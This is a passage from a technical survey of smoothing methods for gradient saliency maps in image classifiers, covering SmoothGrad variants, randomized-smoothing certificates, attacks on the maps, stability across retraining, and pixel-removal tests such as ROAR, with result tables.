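Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 backgrounds. Every digit class got the same mix of backgrounds, so only the digit was useful for the task. The table gives averages over 256 images for a small ResNet, with the raw gradient as the base method.

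| Method | Localization (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Most of the gain in localization comes from smoothing of any kind, and adding the noise to the weights instead of the input raises the score by only about 0.01 more. The faithfulness correlation, which compares the attribution of groups of pixels with the effect of altering them, rose by at most 0.03, while its standard deviation across images was about 0.15. The largest difference was in stability. Either NoiseGrad or FusionGrad had the best localization score on each of six architectures, but FusionGrad, which adds noise to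 both the input and the weights, beat NoiseGrad, which adds it only to the weights, on only four.

Despite the earlier gain in stability, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, found FusionGrad less stable than SmoothGrad on all three networks they tested, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet50, FusionGrad's sensitivity score was 0.855 and SmoothGrad's was 0.639, where a higher score means less stable. Sampling error may partly explain the result.

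NoiseGrad also works with methods that explain a neuron by searching for an image that activates it as strongly as possible. SmoothGrad does not apply to these methods because there is no given image to add noise to. Bykov and colleagues search for an image that maximizes the neuron's average activation across the altered networks, and they report clearer pictures.

### Smoothing without sampling

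For a single ReLU, the smoothed gradient has an exact formula, Φ(x/σ), so nobody needs to sample it. Satkiewicz and colleagues use the same function at every ReLU of a trained network, but only on the backward pass. Suppose z is the value entering a ReLU and v is the signal coming back to it. Ordinary backpropagation passes on v if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Their version passes on

v × Φ(z/τ)

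where the temperature τ sets how gradual the transition is. A unit that was just below its threshold then still contributes to the map. At max-pooling layers, the winning position no longer takes the whole signal, and each position gets a share proportional to exp(z/τ). The defaults are τ = 0.6 for ReLUs and 0.3 for max-pooling. The forward pass and the predictions stay exactly as they were, and a map costs about one backward pass.

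The result is called a soft pullback, and the family of methods is called Semantic Pullbacks. In transformers, which have few hard gates, the method also blocks the backward signal from flowing through the attention weights and the normalization statistics.

The soft gate only approximates SmoothGrad. Input noise with standard deviation σ changes the value entering a first-layer unit by an amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the unit's weight vector. The soft gate matches SmoothGrad for that unit if τ = σ‖w‖, so a τ shared by all units corresponds to different amounts of input noise for different units. Satkiewicz and colleagues list the shared temperatures as a limitation.

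Stacking layers adds another error, because a soft pullback multiplies the gates' averages as if the gates were independent. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), so its smoothed gradient at x = 0 is 0.5. Its two gates always open together, but the soft pullback multiplies their averages, 0.5 and 0.5, and gives 0.25.

Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, target SmoothGrad's own average more directly with a method called SmoothDiff. A network's gradient is a product of Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives for each layer. SmoothDiff decomposes the expected values of these Jacobians across the network and targets only the nonlinear layers that make the gradient jump. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated, so ReLU(ReLU(x)), whose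 two derivatives are correlated, would be a good test for any method of this kind. Hill and colleagues report a speedup of more than 100 times. Since any such method needs at least one pass through the network, the comparison is presumably with SmoothGrad at well over the usual 50 copies.

Satkiewicz and colleagues report that the soft pullback improves greatly on SmoothGrad for convolutional networks. One of their measures, infidelity, is the squared error from using the map to predict how much the score will change when patches of the image change. On ResNet50, infidelity was 83.3 for the raw gradient, 66.9 for SmoothGrad and 6.0 for the soft pullback. The soft pullback was also much more stable, with a sensitivity score of 0.119 against SmoothGrad's 0.639. On the transformer they tested, infidelity fell only from 8.8 to 6.3, and the soft pullback was less stable than SmoothGrad, at 1.066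 against 0.569.

Smoothing without sampling avoids sampling error, but the user still has to choose a scale. On the convolutional networks, raising τ for ReLUs toward 1 made the maps more stable and lowered both of the study's correlation-based faithfulness scores.

### Training a smoother network

The remaining methods change the network so that its raw gradient needs less smoothing. The simplest is to add noise to the training images. For a linear score trained with squared error to match a target y, the average error over the noise is

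E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, which are the gradient when the score is linear. The effect is similar for a nonlinear score when the noise is small, but a curvature term also appears. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training made maps look cleaner even without SmoothGrad, and that combining the two gave the most coherent maps.

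Another option is a smooth activation, which many recent networks already have. The vision transformers tested in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, use GELU or SiLU. GELU is z × Φ(z), which equals a ReLU averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, minus the bell curve φ(z).

A smooth activation makes the gradient continuous, but it can still change quickly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a model with one unit, H(w·x):

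‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

For GELU, the largest second derivative, max|H″|, is about 0.8. A GELU unit with a weight of 500 still switches on over an input change of a few thousandths. For ReLU, max|H″| is not finite, so the bound does not cover it. The 2026 study of Integrated Gradients reports that its own stabilizing method helped networks with smooth activations as much as ReLU networks, which suggests that smooth activations alone don't make maps stable.

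Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst input within a small distance of each training image:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and ε for the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Finding the worst input took 20 or 40 gradient steps for every batch, so this training is expensive, though a map afterward takes only one backward pass. The smoothing happens in a block after the first convolutional or residual block:

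SmoothBlock(A) = A + Conv(G(A))

A is a feature map, the grid of values that one layer passes to the next. G blurs each channel across neighboring positions, and Conv is a learned 1-by-1 convolution that mixes the channels. Adding A back lets fine detail through if the network needs it.

The comparison covers natural training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the block on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell below gives the results for the three training methods in that order. The last two columns use raw-gradient maps.

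| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Sparseness | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under Gaussian input noise, and the block made them more stable still. But adversarial training increased output-side instability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. Bhusal and colleagues present this as a trade-off that the block mitigates. The block reversed most of the increase on ImageNette, about two thirds on Fashion-MNIST and hardly any on CIFAR-10, and natural training still scored best on all three.

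The trade-off may be partly a result of how instability is measured. The instability score divides by the change in the logits when the input changes. Adversarial training makes that change smaller, so the score can rise even when the maps have become steadier.

In the human study, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced each map. They used a five-point scale to rate whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and the average was 2.08 for natural training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the block. They also rated whether the map made them trust the classification, and those averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the network with the block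 as the most comprehensible.

The students could not check what any of the networks had based its classifications on, so their ratings measure clarity and confidence rather than faithfulness. They put more trust in the classifications of the network with the block, although it misclassifies 19.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9.1% for the naturally trained network. A clear map can evidently make people trust a model more even when it is less accurate.

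### Blurring the finished map

Blurring a single raw gradient is the way to get a smooth picture with the least computation. The blur replaces each pixel's entry with a weighted average of its neighbors' entries, whereas SmoothGrad averages each pixel's entry over the gradients at many noisy copies of the input.

The weighted sum and the rippled score from the start have the same raw gradient, (2, −1, 5), at x₃ = 0. If the features are neighboring pixels, a blur that averages all three gives the middle one an entry of 2 in both models. SmoothGrad can produce different maps for the two models, but no blur can, because a blur uses only the raw map. A blur also mixes the entries of features that may be unrelated, such as pixels on either side of an object's edge.

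A blurred map does have an exact meaning if the blurring comes before the absolute values. By the chain rule, each entry is the slope of the original score when a small soft-edged blob of pixels brightens together, rather than a single pixel. That is arguably a more natural change to a photograph. It is still the slope for a vanishingly small change, though, so saturation and ripples affect it as they affect any raw gradient. (Blurred maps can score well when the test is whether they locate an object.)

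### What each map describes

The table assumes the raw gradient as the base method, with signs kept, except where it names another.

| What gets smoothed | Backward passes per map | What the map describes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | n | The smoothed model f_σ |
| Input and baseline, for Integrated Gradients with T points | n × T | The smoothed model f_σ |
| Weights (NoiseGrad) | M | The average of many altered networks |
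| Weights and input (FusionGrad) | N × M | The average of many altered networks, each smoothed |
| Gates on the backward pass | About 1 | Usually no single function |
| The network, through training | 1, after retraining | The retrained network |
| The finished map | 1 | The original network's response to small blobs |

Soft pullbacks are the hardest to place. With one layer of ReLUs, a soft pullback is the gradient of a similar network with smooth activations. With two layers, it generally fails the test that squared gradients failed, because its entries don't change with each other's features at equal rates. Take the score ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)) with x₁ positive and x₂ negative. The second ReLU outputs 0, so the outer one receives x₁, and the soft pullback is

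(Φ(x₁/τ) × Φ(x₁/τ), Φ(x₁/τ) × Φ(x₂/τ))

The first entry does not depend on x₂, but the second depends on x₁, so no function has this map as its gradient.

A user can check SmoothGrad or NoiseGrad by comparing the original score with the average score of the noisy copies (SmoothGrad) or altered networks (NoiseGrad). This check does not work for soft pullbacks because they leave the forward pass unchanged, so the scores match even if the map is far from the network's real sensitivities. Their faithfulness has to be tested with methods such as infidelity, which alter the image and measure the score.

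A map from a smoother, retrained network can't explain a decision that an existing network made, even if the two networks have the same architecture and training data. The retrained network would have to be the one in use, and on ImageNette, deploying the network with the smoothing block would lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

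## Stability and the link to randomized smoothing

A saliency map is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes. The change might be a little random noise in the image, an alteration an attacker designed to distort the map, or a new training run of the network. A map can be stable in one of these ways and not in the others. A theorem bounds how much a SmoothGrad map can change under small changes to the image, random or deliberate, but it doesn't cover retraining.

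### How fast a smoothed gradient can change

The raw gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, so an arbitrarily small change to the image can alter the map a lot. The gradient of the smoothed model f_σ cannot jump. To see why, suppose the gradient of f is never longer than G, and compare the long-run SmoothGrad maps at x and x + δ. The noisy copies of the two images come from two Gaussian densities, p and q, with the same spread and with centers ‖δ‖ apart. Both maps average the same function, ∇f, so

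∇f_σ(x + δ) − ∇f_σ(x) = ∫ ∇f(u) (q(u) − p(u)) du

The length of this difference is at most G times the integral of |q − p|. For two such Gaussians, the integral is 2(2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1), which is never more than √(2/π) × ‖δ‖/σ. Therefore

‖∇f_σ(x + δ) − ∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ 0.80 × G‖δ‖/σ

where 0.80 is √(2/π), rounded. Doubling σ halves the limit, and the number of features doesn't appear in it.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for both SmoothGrad and C-LIME, but their printed constant, G/(2σ), is too small. The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample. Its gradient is −1 or 1, so G is 1. Its smoothed gradient, 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, has a slope of 0.80/σ at zero, which exceeds the printed limit of 0.50/σ. The error is in a lemma that treats the integral of |q − p| as the total variation distance between the densities, when it is twice that distance. Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives G/σ,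 which is correct but slightly looser than 0.80G/σ.

The theorem guarantees little for photographs. Two maps of length at most G differ by at most 2G anyway, and with σ = 0.15 the theorem's bound reaches 2G at ‖δ‖ = 0.38. Changing every color value of a 224 by 224 photograph by one level out of 255 gives ‖δ‖ ≈ 1.5. Whether SmoothGrad is stable under changes that large has to be tested experimentally.

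Agarwal and colleagues ran such an experiment on their three tabular datasets. They drew ten neighbors of each input, using noise with standard deviation 0.1, and recorded the largest distance between the input's map and a neighbor's. With σ = 1, the average largest distance fell close to zero as the number of copies grew, and SmoothGrad leveled off at about 200 copies. A smaller σ needed fewer copies, although the theorem's limit gets worse as σ shrinks. It probably needed fewer because maps made from few copies differ mainly by sampling error, and gradients vary less in a smaller neighborhood. Using the same noise arrays for both inputs would remove much of that error from the comparison.

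### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses the same noisy copies to protect a classifier's predictions. The network classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the system returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If a noisy copy gets the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the system gives the same answer for every image within a distance

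R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The formula follows from a lemma that moving the image by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹ of any class's probability by at most r/σ. In the worst case, this value falls by r/σ for the top class and rises by r/σ for the runner-up, so the two values cannot meet until 2r/σ equals the original gap between them.

For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and the certified radius R is 0.64. An attacker could shift one color value by 64% of its range without changing the answer. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, the same distance would shift each one by less than half a level out of 255.

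The probabilities are unknown, so the system must estimate them cautiously. If all 50 of 50 copies agree, p_A is at least 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 1.1σ. If all 100,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and his co-authors used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image, which takes over 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 validation images. Even so, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that randomized smoothing scales better to large models and datasets than exact verification.

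The link to SmoothGrad is exact if the system averages the network's probabilities instead of counting votes, a version called soft smoothing. As the number of noisy copies grows, the SmoothGrad map of a class's probability converges to the raw gradient of the soft-smoothed classifier's score for that class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) prove in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that the radius formula still holds for soft smoothing, with the average probabilities in place of p_A and p_B. The link does not extend to logit maps, because the guarantee does not use average logits. It also fails for votes, because they change only in steps and SmoothGrad would average gradients that are zero.

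The guarantee covers only the class that the soft-smoothed classifier predicts. It does not extend to the original network, whose prediction may change after a tiny alteration to the clean image, or to the map. Suppose the average probability of a class peaks at 0.9 for some value of a feature. The feature's entry in the map is positive just below that value and negative just above it, even though the predicted class stays the same.

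The lemma does, however, limit the length of a probability map. Since Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, the gradient of the average probability p has length at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.35 when p is 0.9 and 0.007 when p is 0.999. Rescaling the map for display hides this difference.

People who use randomized smoothing usually train the network on noisy images first. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results with Laplace noise, which is similar to Gaussian noise. At the smallest radius listed, one earlier method had a certified accuracy of 60.4% with noise in training and 12.8% without it. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. SmoothGrad users mostly explain networks trained without noise, so the smoothed model behind their maps may classify images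 much less accurately than the network itself.

### Do smoothed classifiers have meaningful gradients?

Kaur and colleagues tested whether the gradients of smoothed classifiers make sense to people. They started from a photograph and repeatedly changed it to raise the score of another class. With an ordinary network, this produces something like a noisy version of the original. Earlier studies had found that with networks trained to resist adversarial changes, it produces a picture of that class. Such networks are said to have perceptually aligned gradients.

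The smoothed classifier was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with σ = 0.5. Image synthesis took 300 steps, each following the average gradient of the target's logit over 20 noisy copies, which is a SmoothGrad map with n = 20. The total change could have a length of up to 40, far beyond any radius that randomized smoothing could certify at this σ. The resulting images resembled the target classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a synthesized solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. A larger σ tended to produce one complete object, while a smaller σ produced features scattered around the image.

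This experiment supports SmoothGrad less than it appears to. Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye, and the network inside their smoothed classifier had been trained on noisy images. They did not also smooth an ordinary network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly less developed, which suggests that training accounts for much of the effect. But the noise changed at every step, so some averaging still took place over the 300 steps.

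There is also a theoretical reason to credit the training. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment objective from training on Gaussian noise and connects it to this result. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse direction by training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, and found that this made them more robust to attack. In both results, a network acquires alignment in training, and averaging an ordinary network's gradients may not produce it.

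### Certifying the top-ranked pixels

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, adapted the guarantee to the map itself. They wanted to certify that at least i of the map's K highest entries would stay in the top K after any change of length at most ρ to the image.

The lemma behind randomized smoothing applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so they first took absolute values and divided each sampled map by its largest entry. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the entries of the averaged map, from largest to smallest. The overlap is at least i if

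Φ(Φ⁻¹(hᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h₂ₖ₋ᵢ

(the subscript k stands for K). If fewer than i of the top K entries stayed in the top K, some entry ranked below 2K − i would have overtaken one of the top i, which this condition rules out.

With a finite number of copies, every entry also has a margin of error. For an ImageNet image and the usual 50 copies, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.395, so two entries must differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues cut the margin to 0.031 by using 8,192 copies, but the certificates were still practically useless. Their best certificate for squared gradients guaranteed 0.023% of the top entries.

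Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, changes what goes into the average:

1. Compute the absolute gradient for a noisy copy.
2. Set the largest entries, for example the top 10%, to 1 and all others to 0.
3. Repeat for every copy and average.

Each entry is then the share of copies in which that feature ranked near the top. With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, a feature that ranked in the top 10% in half the copies will, with 95% confidence, stay ahead of every feature that did so in less than 32% of them. Since the average share is exactly 10%, fewer than a third of the features can have a share of 32% or more. The feature will therefore stay in the top third of the map.

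Levine and colleagues tested this on 64 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and obtained useful certificates for the top 20% of entries with ρ = 0.03. That is a very small change, about the size of altering 58 of the 150,528 color values by one level out of 255. They note that the certificates seem loose for the larger changes in their attack experiments.

The certificate covers a ranking of the inputs, which may not reflect how much each one affects the score. For the toy score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.01 sin(500x₃), suppose the method marks only the largest gradient in each noisy copy. With σ = 0.1, the sine term has the largest gradient in 74% of copies, so x₃ gets 0.74 and x₁ gets 0.26. The pairwise version of the condition then guarantees that x₃ stays in first place under any change to the input of length up to 0.06, even though x₃ hardly affects the score.

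*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to individual pixels. The method marks the top K% of pixels in each noisy copy's map. It certifies a pixel as important if it is marked in more than 75% of copies, or as unimportant if it is unmarked in more than 75%. Other pixels get no certificate. With σ = 0.15, the certificate holds for input changes of length up to 0.10.

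The experiments covered 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. The methods included the raw gradient but not SmoothGrad. Hardly any of the raw gradient's pixels received a certificate. Relevance propagation did much better, as did RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the score.

The raw gradient's result partly depends on the cutoff. In one comparison, K was 30%, so a pixel with a completely random rank would fall in the lower group in 70% of copies, just under the 75% required for a certificate. With K at 10%, it would fall there in 90% of copies, so given enough copies, the method would certify every pixel as unimportant even if all the ranks were random.

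Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that existing certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose a probabilistic guarantee, "soft stability", that works with any attribution method, and report that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies certification to circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and guarantees which components stay in the circuit after limited edits to the dataset used to find it.

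### Attacks on smoothed maps

Certificates bound the worst possible damage to a saliency map, and attacks show how much damage is achievable in practice. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had already found that small changes to an image can greatly alter a gradient map without changing the predicted class. Levine and colleagues adapted that attack to changes of limited length. It starts from a random nearby image and takes small steps that reduce the saliency of the pixels that originally ranked highest. If a step would change the predicted class, the attack tries a shorter one.

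They attacked several kinds of map for 144 CIFAR-10 images and measured how much of each map's top quarter stayed in the top quarter. Ordinary SmoothGrad was significantly less robust than a slightly relaxed version of Sparsified SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared has no useful certificate but was about as robust as the sparsified version with the same number of noisy copies, so a poor certificate is not evidence that a map is easy to attack.

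These results may make all the maps look more robust than they are. The attack depends on how the gradient changes from point to point, but the gradient is constant inside a linear region of a ReLU network. Levine and colleagues therefore designed each attack on a separately trained network with smooth activations. An attack designed directly on the target network, for instance with the gradient-free formula, might alter the maps more.

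Training a network to resist attacks on its classifications does not necessarily protect its gradient maps. On MNIST, attacks on raw gradient maps left 57.3% of the top quarter in place for an ordinary network and 58.5% for one trained this way. Training the network to keep its maps steady under attack raised the share to over 80%, with a slight loss of accuracy.

Someone who controls the model can defeat smoothing altogether. Noise at 15% is easy to detect because neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and the noise makes them differ. A dishonest developer could therefore build a model that relies on one set of features for clean images and another for noisy ones. SmoothGrad would show the features used for noisy images, even though users submit only clean ones. Comparing the classes predicted for clean and noisy images would not expose the trick if both sets of features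 led to the same answer, but the raw gradient at the clean image might.

### Retraining the network

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, can produce very different maps for the same photograph. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured this in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* by training 30 networks for each of several architectures. For each image, they divided the length of the average map by the length of the map of standard deviations. A ratio below 1 means that the variation between the networks' maps is larger than what the maps have in common.

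They applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, so that is the method to compare it with.

| Data and network | Raw gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 0.435 | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| ImageNette, ResNet18 | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| ImageNette, ResNet101 | 0.444 | 0.577 | 0.470 |

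Smoothing helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 and not at all on ImageNette, though the averages come from different numbers of images, and SmoothGrad's use only 50. These ratios are all below 1, and only Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a network's internal layers, reached ratios above 1. A ratio of 0.789 corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.38 between the maps of two networks, and 0.470 to about 0.18.

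Woerl and colleagues' remedy is to average the maps of many separately trained networks. They calculate that averaging 30 networks' maps raises the ratio about 5.5-fold, but this requires training all 30.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied what happens when the training data changes. They prove a limit on how much replacing one training example can affect a map. For SmoothGrad, the limit is the one for the raw gradient multiplied by

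(constant/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

where the constant depends on the network's weights, β measures how sharply the training loss curves, and c sets the learning rate. Their introduction describes the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent weakens it. If βc is 1, doubling σ lowers the limit by 29% rather than 50%. The multiplier is also above 1 when σ is small enough, although SmoothGrad then hardly differs from the raw gradient. Comparing two upper limits cannot prove that one method is more stable than the other.

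They also bound the distance between the smoothed map and the raw one, which they call the fidelity error, by Λσ√m, where m is the number of features and Λ depends on the weights. The reasoning is that noise moves the image by about σ√m, and Λ limits how fast the gradient can change along the way. The bound can't hold for a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps. Just below a ReLU's kink, the raw gradient is 0 and the smoothed one is about 0.5, however small σ is. As with Mehrpanah and colleagues' measure, the raw gradient is perfectly faithful by definition.

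Their experiments are more informative than the bounds. They trained two ResNet50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and found that the distance between the networks' maps fell as σ rose. But averaging tends to shrink gradients, which by itself lowers the distance between any two maps, so measures that don't depend on scale are better evidence. The results in the table below are for 15% noise and 100 copies. Structural similarity is 1 for identical maps, and top-500 overlap is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in at least one.

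| Networks compared | Structural similarity, raw | Structural similarity, smoothed | Top-500 overlap, raw | Top-500 overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T (a transformer) | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network) | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

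For the ResNet50s trained on different images, an overlap of 0.061 means that about 57 of the 500 brightest pixels were the same. Smoothing raised this to about 109. Two random sets would share about five, so the improvement is real, but nearly 400 of the 500 pixels still depend on the training images.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the map. For a doctor who wants to learn which signs in a retinal photograph indicate anemia, the quirks of one network are a nuisance. An engineer who wants to know why a particular network misread a photograph needs to see those quirks. If two networks rely on different features, their maps should differ, and a method that gave both the same map would be wrong about at least one of them. Woerl and colleagues conclude that the maps tend to describe the model more than the phenomenon it learned, but they do not conclude that the methods they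 tested are bad.

### A constant map is perfectly stable

A method that returned the same saliency map for every image and every network would pass all of these tests, because neither an attack nor retraining could change the map, and its certified radius would be infinite.

When Anani and colleagues computed gradients at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18 instead of at the input, the maps were almost constant, grid-like patterns. These maps had some of the highest certification rates in the study, but they were no better than chance at locating the right object in a grid of four photographs.

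SmoothGrad approaches the same extreme as σ grows. The limit of 0.80G‖δ‖/σ applies to any two images, including photographs of different things, so with enough noise all maps from one network become nearly identical. A study would therefore find greater stability at higher noise levels even if the maps were losing all their information about the image.

Stability can still be a reasonable requirement. For someone interested only in visible changes, SmoothGrad correctly averages out the ripple in x + 0.01 sin(500x).

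For f(x) = |x|, raising x slightly lowers f at x = −0.5 and raises it at x = 0.5, so an accurate explanation has to change sign between the two points. With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad goes from −1 to 1. With σ = 5, it only goes from −0.08 to 0.08, which is far more stable but much less useful for understanding the effect of small changes in x.

A stability score is easier to interpret next to the same score for unrelated images. If the maps of two nearly identical images have a correlation of 0.9 and the maps of unrelated images have a correlation of 0.1, the method is responding to the image. If the correlation for unrelated images is 0.8, most of the apparent stability comes from a pattern that appears in every map.

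## Testing by removing pixels

If a saliency map ranks pixels by how much the network uses them, removing the top-ranked pixels should harm the prediction more than removing any others. Unlike a stability test, a removal test should give a poor score to a map that never changes. In ROAR, the best-known removal test, plain SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Part of that gap comes from the test's design.

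### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test scores one map for one image:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a fixed value, such as black or an average color, a few percent at a time.
3. Run the unchanged network on each altered image and record the probability of the original class.
4. Average these probabilities over all the removal levels.

A low deletion score is good, because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test starts with every pixel removed and restores the most important ones first, so a high score is good.

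Both tests measure the effect of large changes to many pixels, whereas a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a very small change in each pixel. In a linear model, the gradient for a pixel is its weight wᵢ, but replacing its value xᵢ with a fill value c changes the score by wᵢ(c − xᵢ), which also depends on how far xᵢ is from c. For example, if the score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃, the input is (0.9, 0.9, 0.5) and the fill value is 0.5, removing each pixel in turn changes the score by −0.8, +0.4 and 0. The third pixel has the largest gradient, but removing it has no effect, so an exactly correct gradient can get a poor deletion score.

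A second problem is that photographs with blacked-out pixels are unlike anything in the training data. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, removed the pixels that each method rated most salient from ImageNet photographs. For several methods, this changed the network's output about as much as removing random pixels did. Random removal leaves many scattered artifacts, which easily disrupt a network's predictions. They therefore removed the least salient pixels and looked for the method whose removals changed the output least, which only partly solves the problem.

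### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues measured this problem by removing 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet images. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, not from lost information.

Their test, ROAR, retrains for every condition:

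1. Train a network on intact images and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images, from random starting weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map's score.

The study used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes), and trained five networks for each condition. The base methods were the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Each was tested alone, squared, and combined over 15 noisy copies as SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The two controls, which did not use the network, were a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how strongly they resemble an edge. The study reports 18 estimators, but those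 it names total 17, including the controls. It also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The experiments required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 training runs, five per dataset.

The table gives accuracy (%) after pixel removal, with the raw gradient as the base method. On intact images, accuracy was 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, 10% removed | 50% | 90% | Food-101, 10% removed | 50% | 90% |
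|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.11 | 51.10 | 38.12 | 80.66 | 75.80 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 59.73 | 56.30 | 44.33 | 81.17 | 78.91 | 69.58 |
| Raw gradient | 62.12 | 58.29 | 56.08 | 83.79 | 83.09 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.44 | 65.33 | 65.02 | 83.97 | 83.97 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.88 | 32.98 | 12.40 | 79.29 | 64.83 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 41.71 | 33.24 | 9.23 | 79.55 | 67.40 | 15.69 |

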